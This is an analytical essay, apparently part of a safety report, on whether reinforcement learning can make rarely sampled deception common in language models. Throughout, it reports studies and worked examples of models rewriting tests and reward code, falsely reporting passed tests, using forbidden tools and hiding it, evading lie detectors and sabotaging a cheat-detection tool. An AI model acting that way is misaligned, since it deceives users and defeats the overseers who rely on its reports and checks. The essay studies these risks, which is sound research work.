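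Entropy bonuses have had mixed results. In *TGRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO and measured its average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. It scored 67.0% without a bonus, 67.8% with a coefficient of 0.0001 and 66.7% with a coefficient of 0.001. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that a bonus with a fixed coefficient is not enough to prevent collapse.

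An entropy bonus is nevertheless another exception to premise 2. The training program can calculate entropy from the probabilities of all possible tokens, so the bonus also raises the probabilities of rare tokens that no rollout contained. For an option with probability π, the push on its logit is the bonus coefficient times π(−log π − H), where H is the policy's entropy. In the three-report example, with a coefficient of 0.001, the bonus's upward push on the false claim is about a sixtieth of the expected push from reward. The push again shrinks as the option becomes rarer, so the bonus does little to raise the probability of a lie that the policy almost never samples.

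Most of these papers sample at a temperature of 1.0 and draw 4 to 16 rollouts per prompt. *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws more rollouts, at a higher temperature, for difficult prompts. The last column below gives the chance that a group of rollouts contains at least one false claim under each paper's settings, given a choice between "failed" and "passed" in which "passed" has a probability of 0.001 before any adjustment.

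| Source | Rollouts per prompt | Temperature | Groups with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 8 | 1.0, top-p 0.95 | 0 |
| *SALT* | 8 | 0.6 | 0.008% |
| *LEGO-RL* | 8 | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | 4 | 0.3 for one, 1.2 for three | 0.9% |
| *Guided-RLVR* | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* | 16 | 1.0 | 1.6% |
| *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning*, ordinary prompts | 5 | 1.0 | 0.5% |
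| The same method, difficult prompts | 20 | 1.2 | 6.1% |

*SALT* and *LEGO-RL* use the same number of rollouts, but the difference in temperature alone changes the rate of misleading attempts by a factor of about 100. Temperature has a much smaller effect on ordinary performance. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model at temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2, it averaged 37.6%, 38.5% and 39.6% accuracy. A developer could therefore choose a temperature to gain one or two points in mathematics and unintentionally change how often the model tries something misleading by a large factor.

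*Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested much larger groups, of up to 256 rollouts, and found that larger groups gave better final accuracy. It also found that fewer groups contained both right and wrong answers as training went on, so larger groups partly make up for the policy's samples becoming more alike. With 256 rollouts at a temperature of 1.0, about 23% of groups would contain the false claim from the table.

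Extra exploration on difficult prompts deserves particular attention because those are the prompts where the assistant has failures to hide. In the table, it makes a group about twelve times as likely to contain a false claim. The same method stores rollouts with an advantage above 1 and trains on them again every five steps. A single false claim among 20 otherwise equal reports would have a normalised advantage of about 4.4, so it would be stored and the assistant could be trained on it repeatedly.

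## Whether training can reach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows

The separate-logit model overstates the exploration bottleneck, because real networks share weights across answers and prompts. Rewarding one report can therefore change the probability of reports that training has never sampled. Whether premise 2 is still roughly true depends on the size and direction of that change.

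### How rewarding one answer changes another

Suppose the training program samples answer y to prompt x and gives it advantage A. With learning rate η, the update changes the parameters by ηA∇ log π(y | x). To first order, the log-probability of any other answer y′, to the same prompt or to a different prompt x′, then changes by

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η × A × [∇ log π(y′ | x′) · ∇ log π(y | x)].

The term in brackets is the overlap of the two gradients. It is positive if the parameter changes that make y more likely also make y′ more likely, negative if they make y′ less likely, and zero if the two answers depend on unrelated parameters. The approximation holds only when steps are small enough that the gradients barely change. Barzilai and colleagues cite several studies in which large pretrained networks behaved in roughly this linear way when fine-tuned with a small learning rate.

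In the separate-logit model, the overlap between two different answers i and j to the same prompt is Σ_k π_k² − π_i − π_j. This gives the same condition as before for an unsampled answer to gain probability when another answer is penalised. The overlap between answers to different prompts is zero in this model.

Now let the prompts share weights. Suppose that at some point in each report the assistant chooses between a candid version and a flattering one, and that the log-odds of flattery are w · φ(x). Here φ(x) lists the features that the network has extracted from the situation, and w is a set of weights it uses on every prompt. If π is the probability of flattery on prompt x, the expected change in the log-odds of flattery on another prompt x′ is

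η π(1 − π)(A_flattering − A_candid) φ(x) · φ(x′).

The formula doesn't include the probability of flattery on x′, so a tactic that the assistant uses on x′ once in a million reports gains by about the same percentage as one it uses once in a thousand. With shared weights, rarity therefore doesn't give the protection it gave in the earlier exception, where training penalised every admission of failure and rarer lies gained by a smaller percentage.

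For example, suppose flattery on x means leaving out a warning, which the assistant does in 20% of its reports. On x′ it means claiming that a failed test passed, which the assistant does in one report in a million. Raters who like short reports reward those without the warning until 99.9% of reports on x leave it out. The table shows how this changes the rate of false claims on x′, with φ(x) · φ(x′) given as a share of φ(x) · φ(x).

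| Overlap | False claims multiply by | New rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 | one in 920,000 |
| 10% | 2.3 | one in 440,000 |
| 50% | 63 | one in 16,000 |
| 100% | 4,000 | one in 250 |

The transfer nearly stops once the assistant almost always drops the warning, because π(1 − π) is then close to zero. A single related habit with a slight overlap therefore has little effect, though the effects of many such habits could add up. With an overlap of one half, 2.05 million rollouts at the new rate would contain about 130 false claims instead of two, and the evaluator could reward them directly.

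The same arithmetic can also make the false claims rarer. If raters penalised dropped warnings until only 0.1% of reports left out a warning, an overlap of one half would reduce the false claims to about one in 16 million. The overlap can also be negative. For example, a preference for short reports encourages the assistant to leave out warnings but probably discourages it from inventing a long test log.

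### Transfer in real networks

Wu and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning changed a model's perplexity on solutions written by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. On Olympiad problems that only the trained model solved, the perplexity of Sonnet's solutions fell from 1.65 to 1.38. On 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, that neither version solved, it rose from 8.76 to 14.91, so a typical token became about 1.7 times less likely. The model had practically no chance of sampling these exact texts, so training must have changed their probability through their overlap with texts it did sample. The directions of the changes are unsurprising because Wu and colleagues had sorted the problems by which version solved them, but they confirm that training can make unsampled text either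 more or less likely.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, studied training on mathematics problems without access to the correct answers. One baseline rewarded a rollout for agreeing with the majority of its group. A small Qwen model trained this way came to answer "1" to nearly every problem. Its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of problems whose answer is 1.

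On a problem where most rollouts answered 7, a rollout that answered 1 had a negative advantage. Direct reinforcement would have made 1 rarer on that problem, so the push towards 1 presumably came from other problems. The paper explains this with the simplest possible overlap between problems, a bias term in each answer's logit that the network applies to all prompts. When reinforcement on one problem increases this term, the answer becomes more likely on every prompt.

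Specialised knowledge seems to spread much less. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), training raised the solve rate from 10% to 28% on 60 hard problems that it revisited after sampling a success. The solve rate did not change on 293 hard problems that it did not revisit. Even a teacher's worked solution raised the success rate only on the problems it addressed, from 12% to 59%, and did not help with similar problems. The paper does not rule out that successes spread to problems the model already solves sometimes.

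A derivation usually helps with only one problem, but "1" can be given as the answer to any of them. "All tests passed" is more like the "1", because it can be reported after any failed test. A forged log for one particular program is closer to the derivation.

### Whether reinforcement learning teaches new mathematics

Researchers have tested the bottleneck most thoroughly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities, the trained model should keep its lead over the starting model, however many attempts that model gets.

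In many comparisons, reinforcement learning has not reached behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because when the researchers read the starting model's solutions to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

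Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and that training only made it easier to sample. They found that imitating a stronger model could add new reasoning, as expected from the earlier comparison of demonstrations with on-policy updates.

These crossings are easier to establish at moderate k than at very large k. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) repeatedly resampled a set of 3,000 problems and found crossings within 256 attempts in 33% to 70% of the resamples for models trained with GRPO, and in none for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning. Extrapolating to 100,000 attempts produced crossings so often for both kinds of training that the test could no longer tell them apart.

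Totals also don't show which problems a model has gained and lost. Wu and colleagues compared each model's empirical support before and after training, question by question, using thousands of attempts on most questions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for an unusually long time gained 48 questions and lost 175. It could solve another 2,388 both before and after training. Every trained model in the main comparison lost more questions than it gained.

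Forgetting three old ways to mislead an evaluator does not make a model safe if it learns a new one, so the gains matter to a developer worried about deception even when the losses outnumber them. The starting model in this example had failed on 841 questions, and the trained model succeeded on 48 of them, or 5.7%. For OLMo-2, a one-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues tested with 256 attempts per question, the figure was 83 of 682, or 12%. Some of these gains may be due to luck in sampling, but the evidence usually cited for the bottleneck still includes behaviour that the starting model did not show.

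*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems with no success in 256 attempts became solvable early in training but were lost again later. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even though the model has learned to solve new ones. The Countdown experiment by Zhou and Li gives less support to this view. Of 91 problems that the model solved at step 50, it solved only 58 at step 275, and it gained no new ones. However, the checking program could not read the late model's answers to the 33 lost problems, so the count mixes lost solutions with broken formatting.

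Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then sampled the starting model 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once. Its original failures were under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. With ordinary sampling, it already solved these problems 23.5% of the time at the first attempt. The result is therefore not decisive evidence for the bottleneck, because correct answers were not rare in the starting model, just as lying would not be rare in an assistant that lied in 23.5% of its reports.

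The gap between greedy decoding and sampling can be used to choose training tasks. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), a study of web agents, picked ten tasks on which sampling succeeded more often than greedy decoding. On one task, drawing a line, greedy decoding never worked but sampling worked more than half the time. Training raised success across the ten tasks from 20% to 42%. The paper concludes that GRPO can only move towards a policy that sampling reaches, and on these tasks that idea usefully predicted that training would help.

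### What no successes can tell us

If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a behaviour appears in none of eight independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 31% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound). The bound falls to 4.6% for 64 attempts and 2.3% for 128, so how much "the model never does this" rules out depends on the number of attempts.

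Ye and colleagues tracked 3,795 problems that their starting model had failed in all eight attempts. During training with their own method, the model solved about 65% of them at least once. The method rewards agreement between rollouts and blocks updates on the final answer's tokens, so correct reasoning became more common even though nothing in the reward identified it as correct.

Part of this result may come from repeated sampling, because the 65% is cumulative. Even without training, a problem with a steady 2% success rate would have about an 80% chance of at least one success in ten rounds of eight attempts. But the paper's cumulative average success rate also rose, to about 49%, which chance alone would hardly produce, so the model did learn to solve many of these problems. It is much less clear whether the model was unable to solve them at the start, since eight failures are consistent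 with a success rate as high as almost a third.

A model may be able to solve a prompt even if it fails 64 times in a row. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, reran training from a single checkpoint and compared which prompts had at least one success in 64 samples. In one rerun, 120 prompts went from no successes to some, and 116 went the other way. A prompt with a constant success rate of 1% has a 47% chance of producing a success in 64 samples, so it would switch back and forth like this by chance.

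Choosing problems because a model solved them exaggerates such gains further. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a modified model solved eight problems on which two other models had failed 16 times each. Its accuracy on those eight was 9.4% in the samples used to select them, and 3.6% with 256 samples. A developer looking for new deceptive tactics in a trained model would face the same problem, because the most striking finds would be partly due to chance.

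Failures can also result from the test's limits. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) raised one model's maximum response length from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and the share of problems that counted as hard fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. An audit that stops a coding agent after a few steps could similarly miss deception that takes longer to carry out.

Some results are too large for sampling noise to explain. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) identified 40 agent tasks on which the starting model had failed in all 64 trials. After ordinary GRPO training, the model solved 27 of them at least once in four trials, and seven of them in all four. Even if the starting model's success rate on every task had been at the 4.6% upper bound, it would be expected to solve only about seven of the 40 at least once in four trials. With the paper's own method, which improves how credit passes back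 through an episode, the trained model solved 36.

The same starting condition led to a different outcome on mathematics problems. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) tracked 147 problems through 1,200 steps of GRPO. The starting model had failed each of them in all 64 attempts. After training, the model still failed more than three quarters of them in all eight attempts. Given the different outcomes in the two papers, 64 failures are weak evidence about what training will reach. A plausible reason for the difference is that agent tasks share more skills, so practice on one helps with another, but neither paper tests this.

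Longer runs without success sometimes reflect a real barrier. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), the best ordinary reinforcement learning method left 1,346 problems unsolved after four million generations. A guided form of self-play eventually solved close to 10% of them. The comparison favours self-play because it includes only problems the other method failed to solve, but it suggests that the training method can matter as much as the number of samples.

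### Strategies that training rewards in pieces

The clearest example of a model going from failure to mastery is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted puzzles from Manufactoria, an old Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the pattern of colours on their tapes. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with four billion parameters had a pass@128 of 0%. If that covers all 100 test puzzles, none of 12,800 attempts succeeded, and the average success rate was below about 0.023%.

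Training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress, because GRPO had no successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Scores improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with the rate of complete solutions still below 0.01%, so training on partial credit alone would also have looked like a failure.

They finally used partial credit as a warm-up, then switched to all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles completely. Then its success rate suddenly climbed, and it eventually solved the entire family. Each step used 768 rollouts, so even a 0.1% success rate would have produced about 350 complete solutions before the climb.

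This result refutes a forecast based on the starting model, but it is consistent with a sampling bottleneck at each step. Training reinforced partial solutions, which made complete solutions more likely through shared weights. Once the model had sampled some complete solutions, they earned reward. Premise 2 failed during the warm-up, and the later stage worked much as expected under the practical reading.

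Easier tasks can provide a similar bridge to harder ones. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) trained models to find a path through a graph. All the methods it tried could learn the task with three paths of three nodes leading from the centre, but all of them, including one designed around best-of-n sampling, failed with ten paths of ten nodes. Mixing easier graphs into the training data made the hard task learnable. *POPE* (2026) describes a feedback loop that arises without such a bridge, in which a model keeps sharpening its answers to easy problems and stops learning on hard ones.

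Deception could grow through the same kind of partial credit. A rater might score the coding assistant's reports on a failed repair as follows: 0.5 for a plain admission, 0.55 for an admission that dwells on the progress made, 0.65 for leaving out the failed test, 0.8 for saying that the tests look good, and 1 for claiming that they all passed. If each version turns up in 1% of reports once the previous one has become the norm, the outright lie starts with a probability of one in 100 million. At that probability, a run of 2.05 million rollouts would have about a 2% chance of sampling it even once. But the next small exaggeration always appears in about one report in 100, so training can reinforce each version in turn until the lie is common enough to be sampled.

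Human raters tend to give a slightly more cheerful report a slightly higher score, so they give partial credit even though nobody designed them to. A program that only checks whether a report contains the word "passed" gives no partial credit.

The ladder also works only if each step raises the reward. Suppose that half the time, the rater catches the vague claim that the tests "look good" and gives it 0. The claim then averages 0.4, less than the 0.65 for silence about the test, so training pushes the assistant back before it reaches the lie. Barzilai and colleagues identified this condition, and whether it holds depends on the model as well as the evaluator. The first false sentence raises the reward of an assistant that can keep its cover story consistent, but lowers the reward of one that contradicts the story two sentences later.

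A 2017 experiment shows that training can produce a deceptive strategy without drawing on human text. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots from human judgements. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked closer to the goal, and a second network learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward. One robot that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only looked to the raters as if it was grasping the ball.

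The robot had not been trained on stories about fraud and had no concept of a rater, so it deceived only in the sense of earning reward through a false belief. It could probably learn the trick because movement is continuous. A hand slightly closer to the line of sight looks slightly more like a hand on the ball, so each small change would have pleased the raters a little more. The case is an anecdote with no count of how often it happened, but it shows that deceptive strategies can arise without a pretrained prior. OpenAI addressed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

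### From one kind of cheating to another

Partial credit works only if the evaluator rewards every stage. Because behaviours share weights, training could also produce misconduct that no evaluator has rewarded. Two experiments by researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators looked for such misconduct.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious forms of cheating. The model could earn reward first by agreeing with a user's political views, later by praising poor work, and then by altering a checklist to make unfinished tasks look complete. In a final task, used only for testing, the model had access to the code that calculated its reward.

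After the whole series, the model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A version that had not gone through the series never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is below about 0.003%. Training on the milder forms of cheating therefore raised the rate at least 45-fold, to 0.14%. Since training had never rewarded tampering with the reward code, the increase must have come from overlap between tampering and the milder cheating.

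The model still tampered in only about one trial in 730. If the final task had been part of training, about 1% of groups of eight rollouts would have contained an attempt, which is often enough for reinforcement to make tampering more common. The result depended on artificial tasks that showed the model each opportunity directly, so it did not have to discover that reward code existed or where to find it.

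Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning that were open to known cheats, such as ending a test program early so that it reported success. The researchers had taught the model about these cheats beforehand, either through further training on synthetic documents that described them or through the prompt. This teaching is the "something else" that introduces the behaviour in the original argument, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model would have discovered the cheats on its own.

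Once the model had learned to cheat on the tests, it also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a tool that would detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training then improved its behaviour in conversation, but much of the misconduct in agent tasks remained.

When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but this mostly did not spread to other misconduct. The overlap in the formula depends on the whole context as well as the action, and a cheat that the prompt permits seems to overlap less with sabotage than the same cheat done against the developer's wishes.

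This makes transfer hard to predict from a list of what the evaluator rewards. Denison and colleagues found that retraining the model to avoid the milder cheats reduced its tampering but did not eliminate it, so the overlap between behaviours that lets misconduct spread does not reliably let retraining remove it.

### How far the mathematics results carry over

When a model fails a mathematics problem 128 times, it most likely can't solve it. Inability almost certainly doesn't explain why an assistant writes 128 honest reports, since it could write a convincing false one on request. The strongest evidence for the bottleneck is that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, so it offers little reassurance about deception.

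Du and colleagues show how easily training brings out such abilities. They identified internal features that reinforcement learning had strengthened, most of them related to layout and marking answers, and turned them up in the starting model. The share of answers in the required wrapper rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, compared with 53.3% for the trained model. About 86% of the change in such features occurred within the first 50 training steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. Reporting a failure as a success can likewise be a change in presentation that requires no new skill.

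Deceptive answers can also earn some reward more often than results in mathematics suggest. A wrong solution to a hard problem usually scores zero, which gives training nothing to learn from, whereas raters give intermediate scores to reports that slightly distort the truth. This difference may shrink, because the method of Zhu, Liu and colleagues produces an update even from a group with no successes. It ranks failed solutions by how much uncertainty the model showed near the start and penalises the more uncertain ones more heavily. The method raised pass@256 on the 2024 AIME problems by 10 points. If none of an assistant's honest reports earned full marks, such a method would keep changing the policy where ordinary GRPO would not.

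In other respects the mathematics results may overstate the danger. When a model can't solve a mathematics problem, it has no other answer that earns reward, but a model that could write a misleading report can usually earn at least some reward with an honest one. Each time training rewards an admission of failure, false claims become slightly less likely, including on related prompts. A lie that would have earned reward can also be penalised if someone inspects the test log, whereas a correct proof stays correct however often someone checks it.

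The comparison with mathematics problems is closest for deceptions that are hard to construct, such as a forged log that must agree with the code, the timestamps and answers to later questioning. Most attempts at such a forgery, like most attempts at a hard proof, contain an error, and an evaluator who finds it may give no credit for the rest. Most of the 147 mathematics problems stayed unsolved after 1,200 steps, which is a reasonable guide to how slowly training might find such a forgery, but a poor guide for a simple false claim such as "all tests passed".

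## What experiments on deception and reward hacking show

Training can make a deceptive strategy common by amplifying one the model already used or by discovering one it had practically no chance of sampling. Only discovery would contradict the practical reading of the exploration bottleneck. To tell the two apart, researchers need to count how often the model used the strategy before training, in a sample large enough to catch rare cases, and then train the model without seeding it with examples or hints. Few experiments on deception meet both conditions, so part of the evidence has to come from experiments on reward hacking.

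Two studies from 2024 found that training on feedback can teach models to mislead. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback and had people check the answers under a time limit. Training did not make the answers more accurate, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when only 2% of users were susceptible, and behaved normally with everyone else. Both studies tested whether feedback leads to deception, and focused less on how rare the deception was before training.

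### Models that deceive before training

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* gives rates for three small models on three tasks, before and after GRPO training for task success alone. In a role-play, the model plays a professional with a secret bad motive or a mistake that nobody else knows about. A user asks about it, and a reward model scores the answer. In a question-answering task, the model earns reward for correct answers and can search for them, but it also has a forbidden tool that supplies them. In a shopping task, it has two restricted tools that make purchases easier. The table shows the rates for each task.

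| Measure | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play: deceptive answers | 88.3% → 93.4% | 80.9% → 76.7% | 69.0% → 30.9% |
| Questions: forbidden tool used | 0.2% → 99.7% | 0.9% → 99.9% | 0.1% → 100.0% |
| Questions: tool used and passed off as ordinary search | 0.1% → 14.6% | 0.1% → 7.4% | 0.0% → 5.2% |
| Shopping: restricted tool uses per episode | 5.17 → 1.02 | 1.52 → 1.05 | 1.38 → 1.16 |

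According to the paper, training drove deception to nearly 100% on all tasks. The table supports this only for the forbidden tool in the question-answering task. In the shopping task, the average number of restricted-tool uses per episode fell. The claim could still be true there, because an average of one use per episode could mean that almost every episode contained one, and the trained models made almost no successful purchases without the restricted tools. But the average doesn't show what share of episodes contained a use.

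The role-play results contradict premise 3, at least for prompts that give the model something to hide. All three models deceived the user most of the time before this training began. They had already been tuned to follow instructions, so they were not raw pretrained models, but they are typical of the models developers start from.

However, training did not reliably amplify this deception. Qwen3-8B's score from the reward model rose from −4.31 to 3.16 while its deception rate fell by more than half. The spread around these averages was wide, and the changes for the other two models were smaller than the spread. Even a strategy that appears in most rollouts is reinforced only if the reward model scores it above the alternatives, and this reward model apparently did not score deception higher.

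The question-answering task shows amplification much more clearly. If the paper's margins of error are 95% intervals, they imply a test of about 50,000 questions, so even the lowest starting rate, 0.1%, represents about 50 uses of the forbidden tool. With five rollouts per question, which the paper lists for its own method, between 0.5% and 4.4% of groups would have contained at least one use at the start. By the end of training, the models used the tool on practically every question, even when they had started at 0.1%.

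Presenting a forbidden tool's output as the result of an ordinary search is a lie, though using the tool is not in itself one. Such concealment rose from at most about 0.1% of answers before training to between 5% and 15% afterwards, even though an evaluator who sees only the final answer has no evident reason to prefer concealed use to open use. The share of tool use that was concealed did not rise in the two models where it can be estimated. It went from at least a fifth to about 15% for Gemma, and from roughly a tenth to 7% for Qwen3-4B. Training seems to have rewarded use of the forbidden tool, and concealment increased alongside it.

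In the same task, a behaviour also came back after training had almost eliminated it. Before training, the three models answered between 16% and 33% of the questions correctly without the forbidden tool. Afterwards, that figure was 0.0% for all three. The paper's own method starts from a deceptive model and adds a monitor that reads the whole episode. The agent loses reward whenever a separate verifier accepts the monitor's accusation. Under this training, Qwen3-8B stopped using the forbidden tool and answered 47.4% of the questions correctly by permitted means, even though honest searching had become about as rare as cheating originally was. Penalising the dominant behaviour probably helped, because probability then had to shift to other behaviours.

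A fixed monitor worked less well. Deception fell at first and then rose sharply in some runs. The paper attributes the rebound to single deceptive answers that the monitor missed, which earned reward and became more common. Amplification should begin this way if the bottleneck argument is right, but the published curves are averages, so they can't show which answer started the rebound.

### Labels that prefer lies

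The researchers could not directly control how strongly the evaluator favoured deception in these tasks, but Cundy and Gleave (2025) could in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with one truthful answer and one lie. In one example, an internal log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Cundy and Gleave counted an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the prompt.

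Simulated raters preferred a lie to the truth about 73% of the time when a lie detector missed it, but rarely when the detector flagged it. Cundy and Gleave could adjust the detector's sensitivity to change how often the raters preferred lies. They trained models on the same preference labels in two ways. GRPO sampled new answers from the model and scored them with a reward model trained on the labels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained the model on the fixed pairs of answers and never sampled from it.

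When the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies, models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers. DPO kept the rate below 25% at realistic detection rates. In one GRPO run with a detector that caught 57% of lies, the trained model lied in 93% of its answers, compared with 8% when the detector caught 95% of lies.

Training amplified a tendency to lie that the model already had. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lied in 22% of its answers, mostly when the prompt said that somebody was forcing it to lie or when the lie was harmless. Before applying either method, Cundy and Gleave also fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers. With a detector that caught 70% of lies, between a quarter and a third of those answers would have been lies.

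Surprisingly, the fine-tuned model did not lie at a substantial rate, but GRPO did not require one. If the model had lied in only 1% of rollouts and that rate had never risen, the full run of 150,000 rollouts would still have contained about 1,500 lies.

GRPO, the on-policy method, produced far more lies than DPO, which weakens the case for finding on-policy training reassuring because the model learns only from its own answers. Cundy and Gleave suggest that GRPO could compare several answers to the same question and learn which earned more reward, whereas DPO saw only one pair per question and mostly learned the raters' average preference. Their GRPO runs also included a small entropy bonus, which encourages exploration. The need to sample a lie slows training only while lies are rare. Once the model produces them readily, sampling helps it find the ones that score best.

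Models trained with GRPO stayed honest under a strong KL penalty even when the detector caught only about 70% of lies, which is consistent with the formula for the optimal policy under such a penalty. When the penalty coefficient was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. The coefficient mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

That last result arose because the labels contained few undetected lies at high detection rates, so the reward model had little chance to learn to reward them. In a variant where the reward model learned from the true scores, it recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the detector caught 70%, but only about 35% when the detector caught 88%. Training with this reward model also led to more lying at a given detection rate. When undetected lies are rare, a model may therefore stay honest either because the policy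 never samples one or because the reward model has seen too few to reward one when it appears. An experimenter who looks only at the final, honest model could easily mistake the second cause for the first.

### Where cheating can stand in for deception

Researchers have studied reward hacking in more detail than deception, partly because a program can often count instances of it exactly. Whether the results also apply to deception depends on what is being compared.

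Results on reward hacking carry over well to deception where the mechanics of sampling are concerned. The update works the same way whether the rewarded tokens rewrite a test or misreport its result. If a cheat that appears in one out of 1,000 rollouts becomes the dominant behavior in a training run, a lie that appears equally often and has the same reward advantage over the alternatives can too.

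Some cheats deceive people, but many do not. If the coding assistant replaces a test with one that always passes, a developer who reads "14 tests passed" will be misled. But a model might also hard-code answers where anyone reading the program can see them, or write in its answer that it changed the problem because it could not solve the original. *Countdown-Code* separates reward hacking from scheming on similar grounds, because reward hacking requires only a loophole, not a hidden agenda.

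Starting rates and onset times for cheating are poor estimates for deception, although the way one grows is good evidence about the other. Developers train chat models at length not to lie to users, but fewer of their examples may concern edits to a test file. Small distortions also earn partial credit from human raters, but not from a pass-or-fail program. Finally, a cheat that gets past a grading program keeps working until somebody fixes the program, whereas a lie may have to hold up under questioning.

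### Cheating with and without examples

In the *Countdown-Code* environment, a model combines given numbers to reach a target. It submits both a program file with its solution and the file that tests the solution. The model can therefore earn full reward by solving the puzzle, changing the numbers or the target, or rewriting the test. A separate program, not used in training, checks the answer against the original puzzle, so the researchers know exactly how often the model cheats.

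Eight instruction-tuned models were first trained by reinforcement learning alone, and only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six improved at the puzzles but did not get past the bottleneck during the run, although the loophole was open throughout and the test file was in the prompt.

The result doesn't establish that the two exceptions are cases of discovery. The published curves are smoothed averages over batches, and they would look much the same whether the model initially cheated once in 1,000 attempts or once in a million. Reinforcement learning could have started from a few cheats the model was already producing.

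Next, the researchers fine-tuned the resistant models before reinforcement learning, as many developers do. They used 15,599 solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed its own tests. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not find a legitimate solution. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept, fewer than 200, were cheats.

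After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, however, several had begun to exploit the loophole. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended with cheating rates above 96%. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model with seven or eight billion parameters that stayed near zero. Two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%.

The most informative result comes from a control experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in which the researchers removed the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. The loophole and the reward were the same in both runs, and the fine-tuning data differed by little more than 1%. This is strong evidence that the starting policy can determine whether training finds a rewarded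 behaviour. An audit after fine-tuning can also miss the danger, because the model trained on the cheating examples looked almost as honest at that point as the control model.

The share of cheats in the data mattered more than their number. After fine-tuning on only 2,000 examples, of which 100 (5%) were cheats, Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time. The same model had cheated less than 20% of the time after fine-tuning on a larger dataset that contained more cheats. Higher shares also made cheating start earlier in all three small models tested this way.

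Fine-tuning on mostly honest examples may even reduce cheating. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached a cheating rate of about 60%. What appears to be the same model levelled off at about 19% after fine-tuning on data with 5% cheats, and at roughly 45% to 52% when the share of cheats was higher. Fine-tuning had presumably taught it to solve more puzzles, so there were fewer it could pass only by cheating.

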